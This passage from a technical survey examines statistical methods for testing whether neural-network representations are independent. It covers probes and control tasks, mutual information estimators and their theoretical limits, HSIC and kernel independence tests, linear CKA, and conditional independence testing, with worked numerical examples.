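Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to guard against a false positive in which a researcher concludes that a representation encodes grammar when the probe has only memorised words. The tasks check whether a probe's success comes from memorisation, so they cannot make a probe's failure evidence of separation.

Choosing probes for their selectivity makes it easier to claim that two representations are separate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. With the same dropout, a bilinear probe scored 90.4 per cent with a selectivity of 16.7, and a network with two hidden layers scored 94.7 per cent with a selectivity of 1.3. An auditor who preferred the more selective probe would have missed information that the network found. Hewitt and Liang say that a researcher might prefer the network for this task,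 because a bilinear probe cannot access some information about sentence structure.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found a similar pattern in the speech model XLS-R. With a linear probe, their estimate of the information about which word was spoken peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The estimates were higher when they fine-tuned the remaining layers as part of the probe, which showed that later layers still held word information in nonlinear form. Someone using only the linear probe could have concluded from the fall that those layers were becoming separate from word identity.

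High accuracy on a control task is an advantage when the finding is negative. If a probe can learn random tags with 92.8 per cent accuracy but cannot predict gender, its failure is more informative than that of a probe with only 64.0 per cent accuracy on those tags. But the control shows only that the probe can recover word identity, which may be much easier to find than the suspected leak. Planting a dependence of known strength and checking whether the probe detects it is a more direct test of power.

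The right baseline for a positive finding is still the same probe trained and tested on shuffled pairs. Lee and colleagues describe a study that used this baseline to test whether embeddings linearly encode attributes such as age and occupation. If a probe predicts held-out tags reliably better than it does after shuffling, the representation is not independent of the tags, whether the probe relied on grammar or on a memorised list of words.

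## Mutual information estimates between the layers of a network

A probe predicts one chosen target, such as a word's tag or a writer's gender. A claim that two layers are separate covers every property, so it seems natural to estimate the mutual information between them. The best-known attempt estimated how much information each layer of a small network shares with the input, and it started a dispute about whether the estimates reflected mutual information at all.

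### The dispute over compression

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on a yes-or-no task. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, and the layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To estimate information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated the combination of bins across a layer as that layer's value. They repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations.

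Early in training, each layer's information about both the input and the label rose. Its information about the input then fell for most of the remaining training, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed this fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They believed that compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

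*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) reproduced the fall in estimated information about the input, called compression, in tanh networks. When ReLU replaced tanh, this information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Tanh networks still compressed when each update used the whole dataset, so random batches were not the cause. Some networks that did not compress also generalised well.

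Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a single neuron. Let X be standard normal, and sort the output tanh(wX) into 30 bins. X determines the bin, so their mutual information equals the bin's entropy. At w = 0.05, most outputs fall into a few central bins, and the entropy is 1.7 bits. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and it rises to 4.9 bits. At w = 100, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, and the entropy falls to 1.15 bits. The weights of a tanh network typically start small and grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls. But the exact output determines X at each of these weights, so the true mutual information is always infinite.

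*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) applied this argument to whole networks. In a deterministic network with activation functions like tanh, a layer's information about a continuous input is infinite. For a discrete input, it equals the input's entropy for almost all weights, because different inputs give different vectors, as in the language models discussed earlier. Every layer in the original experiment therefore shared exactly 12 bits with the input throughout training. The curves approached this constant when Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed them with narrower bins.

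The binned curves did measure clustering, because when the vectors for one class move closer together, they occupy fewer bins. To study this, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes the true information finite and able to change. In the tanh network, the information rose as the vectors spread out and fell as they clustered. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal removed both the tight clusters and the compression, and test accuracy was 98 per cent instead of 97.

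### What the dispute means for two latents

By the data processing inequality, binning two latents of the same input cannot increase the mutual information between them, but it can hide much of it. A researcher may therefore find little shared information between two latents that determine each other exactly, if the relation lies in differences smaller than a bin.

In high dimensions, counting bins has the opposite fault and can give a high estimate for unrelated representations. Two bins for each of 768 coordinates make 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, so each of 10,000 examples will probably fall in its own cell. The estimate is then log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, even for vectors from unrelated texts. Shuffling the pairs exposes the problem because the estimate doesn't change. Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier. With only two bins per neuron, the entropy of every layer stayed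 close to the logarithm of the number of images throughout training.

Adding noise to the latents makes the mutual information finite, but the estimate depends on how much noise is added. A standard normal latent shares 3.3 bits with a noisy copy of itself when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. If the network divides the latent by 100 and the next layer multiplies it by 100, the network still computes the same function, but the estimate with noise of 0.1 falls from 3.3 bits to 0.007. A low estimate is evidence of separation only if the noise or rounding used to compute it exists in the system.

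Even when the noise is part of the network, estimating mutual information can require a lot of data. Goldfeld and colleagues prove an error bound for their noisy networks that grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For their small network, the bound required 4 billion samples, although the estimates stopped changing at 4 million.

### Training a critic

For larger layers, researchers often train a neural network to estimate the information. Most such methods start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which compares real pairs (x, y) with shuffled ones. For any function T for which the averages are finite,

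I(X; Y) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by e^T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a new distribution. The inequality holds because its two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of real pairs to this new distribution, and that divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when T equals log [p(x, y) / p(x)p(y)] plus any constant.

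For example, let X and Y be the same fair coin flip, and let T equal t when they agree and 0 when they differ. Real pairs always agree, and shuffled pairs agree half the time, so the bound is t − log((e^t + 1)/2). It rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.55 bits at t = 1, and approaches the true value of 1 bit as t grows.

*MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, uses a neural network for T, which later papers call the critic. Each training step averages the critic's output over a batch of real pairs. It then shuffles the y's, averages e^T over the new pairs, and subtracts the logarithm of that average from the first average. The critic's weights are then adjusted to raise the result. A network of fixed size cannot represent every function, which can only lower the best value, as *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) points out.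 On a finite batch, however, the estimate can exceed the true information, because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average and the method therefore subtracts too little.

InfoNCE, another widely used estimator, gives the critic a matching task. From a batch of K pairs, it takes each x and scores it against all K y's:

InfoNCE = average over i of log [ e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / (average over j of e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

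The average in the denominator includes the true partner, so it is at least 1/K of the numerator. The ratio is therefore at most K, and the estimate at most log K. With batches of 128, the cap is 7 bits. The vectors of the text-embedding models Granite and GTR share more than 12 bits, so such an estimate would miss at least 5 of them. In tests on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that InfoNCE varied little from batch to batch but underestimated the mutual information by more as its true value rose. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) notes that the cap is not a problem when the variables share only a few bits.

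The direction of the bound matters more than the cap for a claim of separation. Even with unlimited data, a value near zero shows only that this critic detected little dependence. In the earlier squaring example, X and Y = X² are uncorrelated but share 0.918 bits. Suppose the critic is T = axy for some number a. T averages zero over both real and shuffled pairs, so e^T averages at least 1 over shuffled pairs and the logarithm of that average is at least zero. The bound is therefore never positive for any a. A critic that could square x would detect the dependence. In the example of the encrypted copy, no critic that one could feasibly train would detect the dependence.

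### Why samples cannot certify a large value

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on every possible estimator. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number B. Suppose also that, whatever the distribution, B is no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

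B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits, and ten times as much data would raise it by less than 7 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives a related result, that the sample size needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the information.

The proof uses a second distribution whose samples usually look the same as the first's, but in which X and Y share much less information. Suppose X is a random string of 100 bits and Y is always a copy of it, so they share 100 bits, and an auditor sees 1,000 pairs. Now suppose instead that every string comes from a fixed list of 100 million random strings, which the auditor has never seen. X and Y then share at most 26.6 bits, enough to pick any item from the list. In 99.5 per cent of samples, no string would appear twice, and the auditor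 could not tell the two cases apart. A method that is reliable for such lists must therefore usually give an estimate of 26.6 bits or less in the first case too. The theorem's limit for 1,000 pairs is 27.1 bits.

For a general distribution, McAllester and Stratos keep the most probable outcomes and spread the remaining probability over a limited number of others, each unlikely to appear twice. They also show that *MINE*'s proof of a much better guarantee misapplies a standard inequality. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends their limit to a wider family of dependence measures.

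The theorem still allows reliable lower bounds of a few bits or less, such as those derived earlier from an attacker's accuracy, and these are enough to refute separation.

### Why samples cannot certify a small value

A claim of separation requires an upper bound on mutual information that is close to zero. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, by Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), shows that samples alone cannot provide such a bound for continuous data. They credit the statistician David Donoho with first making the general point in 1988.

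The first construction puts the shared information in a rare event. X is uniform between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε, Y is an unrelated random number. With probability ε, Y is −(X + W), where W is uniform noise between 0 and e^(−a). X and Y then share at least aε nats. If ε is one in 100 million, a sample of a million pairs will contain no related pair 99 per cent of the time. But if a is a billion, X and Y still share at least 10 nats, or about 14 bits.

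No computer stores numbers with that much precision. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds at most 12,288 bits, so a leak this rare could contribute only about 0.0001 bits on average. The leak could still be important, despite the low average, if the rare inputs were the ones that mattered.

The other construction still works after rounding. Let X consist of three 16-bit numbers, with all 281 trillion combinations equally likely. A fixed table, filled in by coin tosses, assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, and Y is the entry for X. X determines Y, so their mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit. But in a million draws, the chance that some combination appears twice is about 0.2 per cent, and without a repeat, the values of Y look like new coin tosses.

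A method whose upper bounds are correct at least 95 per cent of the time for every distribution must report a bound of about 1 bit or more in at least 95 per cent of samples from such tables. Independent data look the same in all but 0.2 per cent of samples, so the method must report such a bound almost as often for them. The bound is uninformative, because mutual information with Y cannot exceed Y's entropy of 1 bit. More computing power would help with the encrypted copy but not here, because the sample contains no information about the rest of the table.

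Any useful upper bound must therefore rely on assumptions about the distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that bounds are possible when the data have a density with a known limit on its steepness and lie within a known, bounded region. Neither assumption is enough alone, and the samples cannot confirm them. Their estimator divides the space into cells and needs many more samples than cells. With ten cells per coordinate, two latents of five numbers each would need far more than 10 billion pairs.

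For two layers of a deterministic network, the assumption about the density can fail in the very case that an auditor needs to rule out. If one continuous latent determines the other, all the pairs lie on a thin surface in the joint space, so they have no joint density. Variables with few possible values are easier to handle, and *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals for variables with a known, finite number of values.

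McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies. A fitted model gives an upper bound on each entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. A low estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that the representations are informationally separate.

### An estimator with consistency checks

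The impossibility results rule out guarantees that hold for every distribution, but an estimator can still be accurate on particular kinds of data. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that this requires that the dependence run through a few hidden variables, that the critic be flexible enough to capture this dependence, and that there be enough samples to cover the hidden variables.

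The procedure usually starts with InfoNCE. Two networks compress x and y to k numbers each, and the critic outputs the inner product of the two resulting vectors. Training continues until the score on held-out data peaks. The estimate is the training score at that peak, because the held-out score tends to be too low. The procedure increases k until the estimate stops rising.

The check for bias splits the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimates the mutual information separately in each part. If the estimate changes steadily as the parts shrink, the procedure extrapolates to an infinite sample. If the trend curves too much, it reports that it cannot give a reliable estimate. The scatter between parts also provides an error bar.

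In the main test, ten hidden pairs of variables shared 4 bits in total, and random networks turned them into two vectors of 500 numbers. The procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 examples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384. A classical nearest-neighbour estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, gave 131 bits in one version and 412 in another. In a test with pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only the digit's identity, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits; the true value was 3.32.

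On a standard suite of 40 datasets, the procedure's estimates were generally at least as accurate as those of plain InfoNCE, but the checks did not catch every failure. On one dataset with a spiral-shaped relation between three-dimensional variables, the procedure estimated 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, although the true value was 1.02, and the result passed the curvature check. Widening the critic's hidden layers from 16 to 256 units raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. Splitting the data shows how an estimate depends on sample size, but a critic that is too small can give the same wrong answer at every sample size.

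Abdelaleem and colleagues do not consider modest underestimates of mutual information a major concern, because these shrink with more data and the researchers mainly want to avoid reporting dependence that is not there. For a claim of separation, avoiding underestimates matters more than avoiding overestimates, because an underestimate makes two dependent representations look independent.

### Many small values of R²

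The requirement of few hidden variables excludes a kind of dependence that is easy to overlook. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian numbers and a regression of one on the other has a given R², then

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

Two jointly Gaussian variables with an R² of 0.01 share 0.00725 bits. Now let X and Y be vectors of 100 coordinates, where each coordinate of X has this relation with the matching coordinate of Y and the pairs are independent. The information adds across pairs, so the vectors share about 0.72 bits, but a regression from one whole vector to the other still has an R² of 0.01.

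Suppose someone has x and must choose its true partner from two candidates, and picks the one with the larger inner product with x. The weak relations soon add up:

| Coordinate pairs | R² of the regression | Shared information | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00725 bits | 52% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.72 bits | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 7.2 bits | 99% |

The sum is correct only if the pairs are independent. If all the coordinates of each vector were copies of a single number, the vectors would share only 0.00725 bits however long they were. An R² averaged over coordinates is therefore a poor guide to the total information unless we also know how the coordinates relate to one another. For jointly Gaussian vectors, canonical correlation analysis solves this problem by finding new coordinates in which each coordinate of one vector correlates with at most one coordinate of the other.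 The formula then applies to each pair.

Dependence spread this thinly is also the hardest for the neural estimators to measure. When Abdelaleem and colleagues divided the 4 bits among 100 hidden pairs instead of 10, their estimator recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 examples. With 500 pairs, each sharing about 0.008 bits, the estimates stayed far below 4 bits at every sample size they tried. In their Gaussian analysis, the number of examples needed to detect any information grows with the square of the number of hidden pairs, divided by the total information.

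Detecting such a dependence can be much easier than measuring it. If an auditor knows which coordinates belong together, a test that adds up the squared correlations of 100 pairs, each with an R² of 0.01, needs fewer than 50 examples, compared with roughly 800 for a single pair. But in real layers nobody knows the pairing in advance, and two layers of 1,000 units have a million possible pairs.

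## Kernel independence tests on high-dimensional data

A kernel test compares two whole vectors at once, so the auditor doesn't need to know which coordinates belong together. The usual statistic is HSIC, which Obliviator used as a training penalty. With suitable kernels, a permutation test of HSIC detects any fixed dependence given enough samples, but it may need far more than anyone can collect.

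Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) demonstrate the problem with a simulation in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*. One coordinate of X and one of Y have a correlation of 0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.5 in the other half. A scatter plot of these two coordinates shows the dependence clearly. All the other coordinates are independent noise, so they leave the mutual information unchanged at about 0.04 bits. Given a reasonably large sample, a standard HSIC test detected the dependence reliably at 4 dimensions, but not at 10 or 15.

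A probe trained on squared error to predict Y from X would fail at every dimension, because it learns only the average of Y for each x. That average is 0.5x in one half of the mixture and −0.5x in the other, so it is 0 overall. By symmetry, a probe predicting X from Y would fail too. HSIC can detect the dependence because the spread of Y grows with the size of X.

### How HSIC works

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel

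k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2γ²)

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

For m pairs, K is the m × m matrix of similarities between the x's, and L is the matrix of similarities between the y's. The next step centres L by subtracting each entry's row average and column average and adding back the overall average. In matrix notation, the result is HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix with 1/m in every position. Then

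HSIC = (1/m²) × sum over i and j of K_ij (HLH)_ij = (1/m²) trace(KHLH)

The sum is large when examples with similar x's also tend to have similar y's. This version is slightly too high on average, which an unbiased version corrects.

With one pair for each outcome in the squaring example (X = −1, 0 or 1, and Y = X²) and γ = 1, the x-similarity is 0.61 between neighbouring values and 0.14 between −1 and 1. The y-similarity is 1 between the two outer outcomes and 0.61 between either of them and the middle one. After centring, these y-similarities become 0.09 and −0.17. Multiplying the x-similarity matrix by the centred y-similarity matrix entry by entry and summing gives 0.124, so HSIC is 0.124/9, or 0.014. With the linear kernel, the inner product of the two vectors, the same calculation gives exactly 0.

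The difference comes from each kernel's features. Every kernel is an inner product of two lists of features, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature of X and each feature of Y. The linear kernel's features are the coordinates themselves, so HSIC with this kernel measures only linear dependence. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, including nonlinear functions of the coordinates.

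HSIC also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that if the kernels never exceed 1, the mutual information in nats is at least half of HSIC. In the squaring example, this bound is only 0.01 bits, although X and Y share 0.918 bits. A small HSIC therefore doesn't imply that the mutual information is small.

In a permutation test of HSIC, shuffling the y's only reorders the rows and columns of L, so one can compute the similarities once and reuse them. The real pairing must count as one of the orderings, or the test may reject independence slightly too often.

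### Which kernel, and how wide?

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) defines a kernel as characteristic if no two distributions have the same average feature list. The Gaussian kernel meets this requirement, but the linear kernel doesn't, because its average feature list is the mean, which many distributions share. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the two representations are independent.

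Distance covariance, a popular alternative, uses Euclidean distances instead of similarities. It is a special case of HSIC, apart from a constant factor. For any fixed reference point x₀, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = ½ (‖x − x₀‖ + ‖x′ − x₀‖ − ‖x − x′‖)

Centring removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one of the two examples. This leaves −½ times the centred distance matrix. The same holds for Y, so squared distance covariance is four times HSIC with these kernels.

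With a Gaussian kernel, the result depends heavily on the bandwidth γ. If γ is much too small, every example is similar only to itself, and K is close to the identity matrix. HSIC is then almost the same for every shuffle, so the test cannot distinguish the real pairing from the shuffled ones. If γ is much too large, all similarities are close to 1, and centring K leaves values near zero. The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets γ to the median distance between examples. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues note in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that no theory explains when this is a good choice. In their simulations of a closely related kernel test, the median rule gave the highest power in one case, but much larger bandwidths worked better in another.

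Sometimes the dependence is at a much finer scale than the distances between examples. One of Xu and colleagues' test problems has a joint density proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy) on a square. The mutual information between X and Y is about 0.21 bits for every positive whole number ℓ, because increasing ℓ just repeats the same pattern at a smaller scale. But a kernel of fixed width averages over more peaks and troughs as ℓ grows, so the dependence becomes harder to detect.

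Their extreme example starts with two independent normal variables and replaces the fifteenth decimal place of Y with that of X. The variables now share one digit, or about 3.3 bits. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so HSIC is above zero and the test is consistent. But changing the fifteenth decimal place barely affects the distances between samples, so the test would need an impractically large sample to detect the dependence. A test on that digit alone would need only a few dozen pairs.

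### Loss of power in high dimensions

Reddi and colleagues argue against the belief that kernel and distance tests work well in high dimensions. They point out that power in a simulation can rise or fall with dimension, depending on how the dependence changes as coordinates are added. For a fair comparison, they propose keeping the mutual information constant. In one experiment, they kept 4 or 8 non-zero entries off the diagonal of a Gaussian covariance matrix while adding independent coordinates. The power of distance correlation, a normalised distance covariance, fell steadily as the dimension grew.

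Part of the confusion about kernel independence tests in high dimensions probably comes from mixing up estimation and testing. The error in estimating these kernel statistics doesn't grow with dimension, but the true value can become so small that the same error hides it. Correcting the bias of distance correlation made the estimates more accurate but did not improve the test's power.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, found a further problem, which is that the tests can become almost blind to nonlinear dependence. To see why, suppose that X has p independent standard normal coordinates. The squared distance between two examples averages 2p, and its typical relative deviation from that average is √(2/p), or about 5 per cent for 768 coordinates. Write L for this deviation. The median rule sets γ² close to 2p, so the kernel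 is approximately

exp(−(1 + L)/2) ≈ e^(−1/2) (1 − L/2)

When L is small, the kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance, which equals ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′. Centring removes the first two terms because each depends on only one example. This leaves the inner product, so the Gaussian kernel behaves like the linear kernel.

The theorem for a fixed number of examples has these conditions:

- Both dimensions, p and q, go to infinity.
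- The variance of every coordinate stays above some positive constant, and its mean square stays below some finite constant.
- The relative deviations of the squared distances shrink at rates a for X and b for Y, fast enough that pa³, qb³, √(pq)a²b and √(pq)ab² all go to zero.
- For HSIC, the kernel is a smooth function of distance divided by the median distance, such as the Gaussian kernel or the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ).

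Under these conditions, the sample distance covariance and HSIC both equal a scaled sum of estimated squared covariances, over all pairs of one coordinate of X and one of Y, plus a negligible remainder. If every covariance is zero, tests based on them have almost no power, however strong the nonlinear dependence. (The result about power also requires a central limit condition.)

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result when the number of examples n also grows. If coordinates have bounded eighth moments and those more than a fixed number of places apart are independent, the result requires n² to grow more slowly than both dimensions, p and q. Taken literally, this condition excludes most audits of neural networks, because with 10,000 pairs, n² is 100 million, while a layer has perhaps a few thousand coordinates.

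In simulations, however, power fell at much lower dimensions. The table gives the share of simulated datasets of 60 pairs in which each test rejected independence at the 5 per cent level. X has independent normal coordinates, and each coordinate of Y is a function of the matching coordinate of X.

| Test | Y = X², 5 coordinates | Y = X², 30 coordinates | Y = log\|X\|, 5 coordinates | Y = log\|X\|, 30 coordinates |
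|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covariance | 99% | 35% | 80% | 12% |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | 100% | 36% | 81% | 12% |
| HSIC, Laplacian kernel | 100% | 78% | 100% | 22% |
| Sum of distance covariances over coordinate pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Power falls for the larger vectors even though X determines Y completely in every column. The larger vectors also contain six times as many related pairs of coordinates, so the loss of power doesn't come from diluting one relation with noise.

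HSIC's power to detect nonlinear dependence depends on how many directions the data vary substantially in. When neighbouring coordinates of X had a correlation of 0.7, Gaussian HSIC detected the squared relation 92 per cent of the time at 30 dimensions, instead of 36 per cent. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distances divided by their mean is √(2/d), where d is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If most of the variance in a 768-number vector lies along five directions, distances vary about as much as they would in five dimensions. HSIC can then detect nonlinear dependence along those directions, but it may miss a leak in a direction with little variance, because the leak barely changes the distances.

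Even linear dependence is harder to detect in high dimensions. Suppose that X and Y each have 768 independent standard normal coordinates and that one coordinate of X has a correlation of 0.5 with one of Y. Someone who knew which two to compare would need about 30 examples for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. HSIC with a linear kernel adds up 589,824 squared covariances, all but one of which reflect only noise, and needs about 11,000 examples for the same chance.

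The last row of the table shows Zhu and colleagues' remedy, which sums the distance covariances of all pairs of coordinates. It keeps its power against nonlinear relations between single coordinates but loses a moderate amount of power when the relation is linear. It cannot detect an exclusive-or, where each coordinate alone is independent of the target. Chakraborty and Zhang instead divide the coordinates into groups, so their test can also detect nonlinear dependence between groups. Their test could detect an exclusive-or only if the two relevant coordinates were in the same group. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no test can detect every kind of dependence in high dimensions when the sample size is fixed.

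### Linear CKA

Researchers often compare network layers with linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which is HSIC with linear kernels, normalised to lie between 0 and 1:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

With linear kernels, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y, so linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, a measure of association from 1970. Zhu and colleagues show that distance correlation approaches the RV coefficient in high dimensions, under the conditions above and the central limit condition.

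A linear CKA of exactly zero means that every covariance between the two representations is zero, which is also the condition for linear guardedness. The representations may still be nonlinearly dependent, as in the squaring example.

A small nonzero linear CKA doesn't show that a linear probe would do badly. Suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and Y is a copy of the second. The numerator of linear CKA is 1 and the denominator is √(100² + 1²), so its value is about 0.01. But a linear regression predicts Y from X with an R² of 1. Linear CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, and the shared information may lie in low-variance ones.

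CKA computed with the uncorrected formula can also be high for independent vectors when there are many more coordinates than examples, because all the examples are then about equally far apart and the centred matrices for X and Y look alike. Reddi and colleagues cite a proof of a similar result for uncorrected distance correlation, which approaches 1 for independent vectors as the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed. A permutation test avoids this false positive because shuffled pairings give equally high values.

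### Learning the kernel

If a fixed kernel suits the data poorly, you can train a better one. In Xu and colleagues' method, one network extracts features from each x and another extracts features from each y. Gaussian kernels then compare these features. The method also adds a small contribution from a Gaussian kernel on the raw vectors, which ensures that the combined kernel is still characteristic.

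Training doesn't simply maximise HSIC, because a larger value may also vary more from sample to sample. For a large sample of m pairs, the power is approximately

Φ(√m × HSIC/σ − c/(√m σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, σ measures how much the estimate varies, and c depends on the significance threshold. The first term dominates as m grows, so training maximises HSIC/σ. This gave much more powerful tests than maximising HSIC alone.

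A network can find patterns even in unrelated pairs, so the researchers split the data. They train the network on one part, fix the kernel, and run a permutation test on the other. If X and Y are independent, the real pairing of the test data is no more likely to score highly than a shuffled one, whatever the kernel, so the false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent.

Data splitting also turns neural estimates of mutual information into valid tests. An InfoNCE critic trained on the first part of the data scores each pair in the second. If the whole test set forms one batch, shuffling changes only the average score of the matched pairs, because the logarithmic term compares each x with all the y's and so stays the same. The test therefore only checks whether real pairs score higher on average than shuffled ones. The cap on InfoNCE makes it a poor measure of large amounts of information but doesn't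 affect the validity of the test.

On independent data, the learned HSIC test, InfoNCE and a related bound falsely rejected independence in 4.2 to 6.4 per cent of 400 trials per setting, close to the intended 5 per cent. On dependent data, learned HSIC usually reached full power with the fewest test pairs. In the Gaussian mixture, its power with 100 test pairs fell slightly as the combined dimension of X and Y rose to 50, but with larger test samples its power was nearly perfect at every dimension.

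These figures exclude the training data, which was 10,000 pairs for combined dimensions up to 30 and 100,000 pairs above that. In another comparison, every method received the same total amount of data. Tests with fixed kernels could use all of it for testing, and they beat some of the learned tests on small datasets. On large datasets, the benefit of learning outweighed having less data left for testing.

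The advantage of learned features was clearest on data where no Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs worked well. One dataset simulated a rat moving around a box and was used to test whether the firing of eight brain cells depended on the direction of the rat's head. The researchers expected any dependence to be subtle. Tuning the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth was not enough, but learned features worked much better.

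A test with a learned kernel can still miss a leak. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some regularity conditions, the measured value of HSIC/σ is close to its true value for every kernel in the family. But the family may lack a suitable kernel, or training may fail to find one, as it would if one representation were an encrypted copy of the other.

### Separate given the topic

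Many claims of separation are claims of conditional independence, which means that X and Y are independent within each value of a third variable Z. For example, two representations of a document will usually both reflect its topic, so a researcher may claim only that they are unrelated once the topic is known.

If Z is a label with few values, such as one of 28 professions, a straightforward test is to shuffle the y's among texts with the same label, which preserves the relation between label and representation. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that for any discrete Z there are tests that keep false alarms at the chosen rate for every sample size and detect every dependence given enough data.

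However, the label must capture the topic distinctions that both representations make. If Z is "medicine" and both representations distinguish surgery from nursing, they will be dependent given Z. Labels also have to repeat across documents. If every document has a different topic vector, there is nothing to shuffle, even though a computer can store only finitely many values of the vector.

Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that no test of conditional independence works in general when Z is continuous. Suppose X, Y and Z have a joint density and, with enough data, a test's false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent for all conditionally independent distributions at once. Then its power in large samples is also at most 5 per cent against every conditionally dependent distribution, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

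*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with another hidden digit. Let D be the thirtieth decimal place of a normal variable Z. X is D plus some noise, and Y is D plus separate noise. X and Y have a correlation of 0.89, but they are independent given Z because Z determines D. A test that cannot read the thirtieth decimal place would miss the link between Z and D, and so would wrongly find X and Y dependent given Z. For every conditionally dependent distribution, there are conditionally independent ones that hide the explanation in the same way, and the test cannot tell them apart. A test that avoids false alarms on the independent ones must therefore also miss the real dependence.

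Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee: for each conditionally independent distribution, the false alarm rate falls to 5 per cent as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for every distribution. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean has only this kind of guarantee among distributions with finite variance, yet it eventually detects every non-zero mean. It was an open question whether a conditional independence test could have the same guarantee and eventually detect every conditional dependence, and at least two published arguments that this was possible contained errors.

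Sutherland proves that if a conditional independence test has a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent, then for any power level above 5 per cent there is a conditionally dependent distribution against which the test's power in large samples never exceeds that level. This holds even among dependent distributions with smooth densities.

But this result is less severe than Shah and Peters's, because power need not be trivial against every distribution. Sutherland constructs a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, that is zero only under conditional independence, and a test whose rejection rate approaches

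0.05 + 0.95 × min(1, Δ/δ)

for any threshold δ that the researcher chooses. It eventually detects every dependence of size δ or more, and has some power against weaker ones. With δ = 0.1, for example, it would reject a dependence of 0.01 about 14.5 per cent of the time in the limit. Lowering δ towards zero as the sample grows would detect everything, but for some conditionally independent distribution, the false alarm rate would then approach 100 per cent at some sample sizes, however large.

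Stronger guarantees require assumptions. If the distribution of X given Z is known, one can draw new values of X for each Z and compare them with the real ones. This might work if the system adds known random noise to X. Otherwise, one can assume that the joint distribution of X and Y changes only gradually with Z, so documents with similar topic vectors can be treated as if their vectors were identical. Some tests control false alarms under several versions of this assumption and, with enough data, detect every fixed dependence consistent with it.

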